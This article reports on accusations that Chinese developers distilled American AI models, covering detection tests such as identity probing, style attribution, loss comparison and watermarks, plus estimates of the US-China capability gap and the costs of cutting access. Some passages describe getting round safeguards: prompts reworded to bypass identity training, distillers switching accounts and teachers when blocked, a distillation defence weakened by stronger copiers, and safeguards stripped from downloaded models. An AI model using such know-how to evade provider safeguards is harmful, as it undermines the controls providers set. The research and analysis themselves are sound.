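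Some of the Kimi users may actually have been talking to Claude, since Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some customer requests on to it. An outsider can rule this out by downloading Kimi's weights and asking the same question on another computer.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more systematically. A program repeatedly reworded 50 initial requests to get round each model's training about its own identity, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers contradicted the facts. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave the largest number of suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

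The researchers checked samples by hand and found that at least 91% of the judge's strict verdicts were correct for each of four models. This shows that the judge could recognise a wrong name, but not how often a model that gives a wrong name was distilled, because the study had no group of models known to be free of distillation.

The results for base models, which have had pre-training but no fine-tuning, are a reason for doubt. The base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 identified itself as another model in 29% of attempts, and the base version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so in 21%. After fine-tuning, the rates fell to 8% for Llama and zero for Qwen. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates as a sign of more distillation in base models. It seems more likely that the pre-training data for both models included many ChatGPT conversations from the web, and that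 developers later trained the models to give their own names. The absence of a wrong name is also only weak evidence against distillation, since a developer can delete "I am Claude" from the examples before training on them.

### What a model's style can reveal

When a model is trained on another model's outputs, the other model's style is harder to remove than its name. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the developer behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight developers. They usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

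Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The result for Kimi fits Anthropic's account, although Moonshot has denied building K3 through distillation, according to AsiaOne. The result for Qwen fits much less well, because Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to Moonshot, yet Qwen3.8 doesn't write like Claude. Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for code and reasoning, which would leave little trace in a short story.

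The judges also identified Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as Claude and Grok 4.7, from the American developer xAI, as GPT. They probably know Claude and GPT best, so they may attribute an unfamiliar style to whichever of the two seems closer. This could explain why they rarely recognised the smaller developers, but it doesn't explain why Kimi seems closer to Claude and Qwen to GPT.

### How a test of descent works

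*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for distillation that compares a model with its own earlier version to see whether there is a change in how easily it predicts a possible teacher model's writing. One of the researchers works at OpenAI.

Each version reads an answer written by the possible teacher, and the researchers calculate the version's loss, the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. The teacher's score is then

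score = earlier version's loss − new version's loss

A high score means that the teacher's writing has become much more predictable to the model. The researchers average the scores over many answers and compare the possible teachers. Suppose there are two, with these invented figures:

| | Text by teacher A | Text by teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version's loss | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| New version's loss | 0.8 | 0.6 |
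| Score | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The test identifies A as the teacher because, between the earlier version of the model and the new one, predictions of A's text improved much more than predictions of B's. A simple comparison using only the new version would point to B, because B's text is easier for it to predict, but B's text was also easy for the earlier version to predict.

To check the method, the team trained 24 small student models, using four starting models, three teachers and two sets of questions. They kept the 19 students that improved with training. The test identified the right teacher for all 19, while guessing among the four possible teachers would be right a quarter of the time.

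Simpler methods did badly. Comparing the new version's loss alone identified the teacher for 29% of the students that had learned from Llama and for none of the others. Comparing the meaning of the answers worked for all of Llama's students, 17% of Qwen's, and none of those that had learned from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These results are a reason to distrust the similarity scores that Lee and colleagues also published, in which Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 were closer to GPT-4o than Llama was.

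The test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text it didn't write. Anyone can compute these for a model with open weights, so outsiders can test Kimi or Qwen more easily than Claude. When Rawat and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model that worked so well as a teacher in *OpenThoughts*, the best match was DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on output from R1, another Chinese developer's model, which R1's licence allows.

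*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that needs only written answers, so it can be used when a developer doesn't provide probabilities. The method compares grammatical patterns and can leave the teacher unidentified if no candidate is unusually close. It identified the documented teacher of every student tested.

All of these results come from cases much simpler than a frontier model. Rawat and colleagues tested student models that had learned from one teacher in the last stage of training. A large developer may use several teachers and then put the model through months of reinforcement learning. If the developer used Claude only to grade the model's attempts, the model might never have trained on Claude's writing.

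### How often the tests could be wrong

Identifying which of four candidate models was the teacher is easier than determining whether a model was distilled from another model at all. When a test is used to support an accusation of distillation, the most important measure is how often it flags models that were not distilled.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained two groups of comparison models to estimate whether a suspect model had been distilled from a teacher model. One group learned from the teacher's reasoning traces, and the other learned only from reference answers to the same questions. The researchers then measured how well the suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. They set the test to flag at most 2% of independent models, and it flagged every distilled one.

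An error rate of 2% is low for one accusation but not for a long series of them. The American security agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models. If an investigator tested an innocent model against twelve teachers, with a 2% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

if the errors were independent. Rawat and colleagues correct for the number of candidates, and they call a model distilled only if two separate sets of questions point to the same teacher.

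The 2% figure also holds only if the comparison models resemble the suspected model in every way except distillation. In Chen and Du's experiment, the independent group had no extra exposure to the teacher's writing. A real developer's model will have been trained on a great deal of ChatGPT and Claude text from the web, so it could look distilled next to such a group even if it wasn't.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that avoids this difficulty, but only for models built directly on another model's weights. A model retains text from late in its training better than text from early on, and the test looks for this pattern. If the original developer shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model should show the same pattern only by chance, so the test's error rate doesn't depend on finding good comparison models. The developer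 could use the test to check whether someone had built a product on its weights without disclosing it.

### Telling distillation from a web full of AI text

Most of these traces could have an innocent explanation, because developers collect AI-written text along with other web pages. A Chinese model could call itself Claude or write like GPT even if its developer never opened an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

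The training stage at which a trace appears would help distinguish the two explanations. Most web text enters during pre-training, so a resemblance to Claude that is weak in the base model and strong after fine-tuning would suggest that the developer added Claude's answers deliberately. Outsiders can check this when a developer releases both versions. The wrong names in Lee and colleagues' study show the reverse pattern, which fits the web explanation better. That pattern wouldn't rule out deliberate use of another model's output, though, because companies also use strong models to rewrite documents for pre-training.

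Moonshot's Kimi K3 reads like Claude, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8, a model of the same age, reads like GPT. The two companies can collect much the same web pages, so the web alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But they may have filtered those pages differently, or Moonshot may have trained on the output of an open model that was itself trained on Claude's output.

The strongest evidence would come from text that never reached the web. A provider can watermark its model's answers by making the model slightly favor certain words, a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. Student models trained on those answers inherit the watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher and detected the watermark in the student's writing. Their test flagged students of an unwatermarked teacher slightly more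 often than the intended 1% of the time, so a provider would need to test such students too before accusing anyone. *TextSeal* (2026) found that watermarking a teacher's reasoning didn't significantly change how much its students learned.

A model could still pick up an ordinary watermark from the web, because honest customers post marked answers there too. A provider could instead use a different mark for each group of suspicious accounts. If Anthropic gave the accounts it attributes to Moonshot a mark that no other customer received, and the next Kimi model wrote with that mark, accidental collection from the web would be a very unlikely explanation. Anthropic could then publish the test, and anyone could repeat it on the downloaded weights. Failing to find the mark would prove much less because, as Rawat and colleagues note, later training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

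## The US-China capability gap and what happens when access is cut

Even a reliable test of whether one model learned from another wouldn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers as a group. One way to find out is to check whether the US-China capability gap widens when American companies cut off access, but estimates of the gap for 2026 range from just over one month to eight months.

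### How to express a gap in months

Suppose the best American model scored 140 on a test in January, and a Chinese model first reaches 140 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind, because an American model was equally good in January. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach American models' current level, so estimating it requires a forecast. By one of scaling01's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out in July 2026, but Moonshot would not match Claude Mythos Preview until late December. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, which makes the forward-looking gap almost nine months.

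Epoch AI calculates the backward-looking gap for every day since 2023. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Scores within a point of each other count as equal. In data to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

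An index like this has to allow for some tests being harder than others. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains one way to do it in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

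The measured gap also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API on 23 October, and counting to that day gives a gap of 52 days.

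### Why the measurements disagree

The table includes a newer Epoch AI average and Barry's cybersecurity estimate from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date | Trailing models | Tests | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese | ECI | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| From January 2026 | Best open-weight | ECI | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
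| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's choice | About 8 months | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's choice | About 2 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 months | Raschka |

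Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. These tests are too easy to separate the best models. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it didn't choose them because DeepSeek scored poorly on them.

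*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally include the answers in training data, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap on unfamiliar work.

Kimi K3's two figures differ because the indexes emphasize different abilities. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 did well on both. The ECI score also included results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

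The gap in cybersecurity is wider than the recent averages for general ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' testing institutes, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

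Some of the figures compare countries, and others compare open with closed models. The distinction usually matters little, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. But Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. So a developer that is neither Chinese nor subject to American export controls can still be half a year behind.

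These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but American companies have had more reason to hold theirs back, because the strongest ones could help with cyberattacks. The real gap may therefore be wider than the measured one.

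The same lag in months can also mean a larger difference in ability than it used to. In January 2025 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, was within about 3 ECI points of the best American one, according to SCSP, and about four months behind by Raschka's count. In 2026 the best open models were again four months behind on average, but because American models were improving faster, that lag amounted to 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

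### Why a narrow gap does not prove distillation

Chinese models are clearly closer to American ones than they were in early 2024. Some accounts of Kimi K3, such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), treated the American lead as gone, but most measurements don't support that. SCSP, which broadly accepts the accusations of distillation, cautions that "convergence does not establish causation." Benchmark scores can't show how much of the improvement came from training on American models' answers and how much from Chinese engineering.

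A follower has the advantage of knowing what works. When OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, it showed that long reasoning could greatly improve a model's answers. Other developers could then devote computing power to the same idea without first having to test whether it worked. Developers also publish many of their methods.

Chinese engineers have contributed new methods, some of which American companies have adopted. Thinking Machines, for example, took much of Inkling's internal design from DeepSeek-V3. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026) quotes a Moonshot manager who credited K3's improvement to the company's own architecture. Moonshot would prefer that explanation, but it lists specific changes that a developer can't get by training on Claude's answers, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters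 during training).

Computing power explains why Chinese developers are behind better than it explains how they have caught up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The figure for China leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Moonshot uses for training. Moonshot used its computing power to train a very large model, K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Some of K3's lead over earlier Chinese models probably comes from its size.

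Developers can also narrow the measured gap by training for well-known benchmarks. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, but according to scaling01, these included no cybersecurity tests and hardly any advanced mathematics. K3 did much worse in both areas when others tested it. Moonshot may have trained for particular tests, or it may have concentrated on the skills its customers pay for, as any company might. In either case, the published scores overstate how much K3 had caught up overall.

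People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation helped narrow the gap. A US official quoted by AsiaOne believes it was the main reason, while people close to Chinese developers say it was only one factor among several. Both could be right if, for example, distillation accounted for 40% of the progress and every other factor accounted for less. Neither side gave an estimate. Both may be biased, since the official's government was preparing tighter chip controls and people close to the Chinese developers would want their engineers to get the credit.

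The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven abilities support the accusations. A model trained on Claude's answers would tend to be strong where Claude answers freely and weak where its safeguards block answers, as they often do for cyberattacks. K3's cybersecurity results fit this pattern, but its poor FrontierMath results do not, because Claude has no reason to refuse mathematics problems. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the best open model in cybersecurity, even though Claude's safeguards led Zhipu to abandon an attempt to copy Fable 5's skills in that field.

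### What happened after earlier restrictions

Economists call an event a natural experiment when it changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Restrictions on access to AI models are only rough examples, because people get around them and other conditions change at the same time. A model released soon after a restriction may also have been trained on answers its developer collected beforehand.

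OpenAI's block on API access from China in July 2024 did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. On Epoch AI's measure, they were 14 months behind in May 2024 and about four months behind when R1 came out the following January. Part of the gap closed before the block, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. But if Chinese developers had depended heavily on direct access to OpenAI, R1 should have been much further behind.

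Chinese developers could still get OpenAI's answers after the block, so it doesn't show how they would have done without any. That is itself an important result, because the restriction was meant to prevent distillation. Researchers in Shanghai trained a model on o1's solutions that November. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, according to AsiaOne.

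Providers have also hidden their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI has done so since its first o1 models, and Anthropic has shown only summaries since Claude 4, released in May 2025. Experiments with small student models suggest that this should hurt a rival considerably. In SCSP's snapshots, the US-China gap grew from about 3 ECI points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, as one would expect if hiding the traces had worked.

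However, a single American release accounts for much of that increase. In Epoch AI's data, Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 raised the best American score from about 150 to 154. The best Chinese score was about 145, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 9 in a day. Chinese developers also had plenty of reasoning examples to learn from, because DeepSeek published R1's traces in full.

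The tighter safeguards of 2026 at first seemed to have a large effect. She Zongming describes two quiet months after Anthropic strengthened its defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models, while Chinese companies had released only smaller and cheaper ones since late July. Many Chinese readers took this as proof that their country's progress had depended on distillation.

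Two months is a short time between flagship models, though. Moonshot usually takes about six, so it probably wouldn't have had a new generation ready by October anyway. It then released K3.1 Pro, which narrowed the gap between the best open model and the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

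She Zongming sees K3.1 Pro as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. The model does rule out the most extreme version of that idea, in which progress stops as soon as access does. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot had done most of the expensive training before July. Post-training is also when a developer would use Claude's answers, and Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July, so Moonshot could have used answers it had already saved.

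### The delays of November 2026

A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), provides the most direct evidence that safeguards against distillation slow Chinese developers. According to the report, Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible.

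Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company. Moonshot had reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Zhipu, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

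These claims rest on a few anonymous sources, and blaming an American company's safeguards is an easy way to explain a late model. But people close to Chinese developers have usually played down distillation, so it is notable that some now say losing it hurts. If they are right, researchers who argue that reinforcement learning has made distillation unimportant are at least partly wrong.

The reported harm from the safeguards is fairly small, however. Zhipu had still hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, which would have been a delay of about a month. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times as large. At the 2026 rate of about 2 ECI points a month, a one-month delay would put Zhipu about 2 points further behind than it had planned.

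Moonshot's change of teacher models also shows the limits of what one or two companies can do alone. OpenAI and Anthropic can make their own models harder to copy, but if Google's and Meta's are nearly as good, a rival loses little by switching to them. In the experiments with QwQ and R1, a slightly weaker teacher even produced a better student. To stop Moonshot from getting frontier models' answers, every leading provider would need effective safeguards, including the makers of open models that anyone can download.

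The much more serious warning for Moonshot in the same Reuters report concerns chips. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before supplying Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. It expects that losing all of that access would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027.

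That forecast is therefore not evidence of how safeguards against distillation affect Chinese developers. It also describes the worst case. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The new rule could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, a longer delay than the safeguards seem to have caused. Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

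The timing will make the next measurements of the gap hard to interpret. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the US government could credit either policy, and benchmark scores won't show which one caused the change.

### How well technical defences hold up

Providers can block suspicious accounts, limit how many requests a customer sends, or show less of the model's reasoning. Researchers have also proposed changing the answers slightly, so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns less. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested one published defence of this kind in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

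The defence reduced a student model's accuracy by about 40% under the conditions its inventors had assumed, but the loss could shrink to a few per cent against a more capable or better-funded copier. Libon and colleagues conclude that claiming a defence works means little without specifying what the copier can do. They warn that a weak defence may be worse than none if companies and governments rely on it and stop looking for better ones.

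The tests covered only one defence and used small models and school mathematics. They didn't cover blocking accounts or summarising reasoning, which the largest providers already do. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that the providers' combined measures have had some effect, even though this one defence was fragile. The delays don't show which measure was responsible, and a provider that knew would have good reason not to publish it.

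These defences also make the product worse for everyone. A defence strong enough to reduce the student's accuracy by 40% also reduced the teacher's by about 20%. Honest customers would either get more wrong answers or have to pay to ask some questions again. It seems very unlikely that a company would accept that for its best model while competitors sell theirs at full accuracy.

### What it costs to close access

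Anthropic gives up very little of its revenue when it blocks the distillers themselves. By the higher estimate, the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Most of these would have been input tokens, for which Anthropic charges $4 per million on Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, the whole campaign would have brought in roughly $6 million to $15 million, and users of false accounts may not have paid in full.

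The main drawback of cutting off access is that it also shuts out customers who aren't copying the model. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off its ordinary customers in China, and Anthropic's ban on companies majority-owned by firms in unsupported regions excludes many businesses that would never train a model. Hiding the model's reasoning does less harm to customers because they still get their answers, but it makes it harder for them to check how the model reached a conclusion.

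The US government's order of June 2026, the broadest restriction so far, also hurt Americans, because Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for almost three weeks. A Brazilian hospital that had built its appointment system on Fable would have lost access to the model through no fault of its own. Foreign governments deciding whether to rely on American models can now cite this example.

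Providers would also lose usage data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones by training continuously on users' reactions, as Cursor does. A company that cuts off foreign users has fewer reactions to learn from, particularly in languages few Americans speak. But the reported gains from this training have been small, and it mostly excludes business customers' data, so for now, losing the data probably matters less than losing the revenue.

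Users who can't get an American model have increasingly good alternatives. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on its release, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and cost half as much. Because ChatGPT wasn't available in China, Chinese developers had little American competition in their home market. A similar restriction on Indonesia or Brazil would give them the same advantage there.

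Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to serve all of these customers itself. But publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A data centre in São Paulo could sell access to Kimi without using any of Moonshot's chips, and the American companies would lose the sales.

The change of supplier could also weaken safety. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request or close the account of somebody who keeps making them, but not once that person has switched to a downloaded copy of Kimi.
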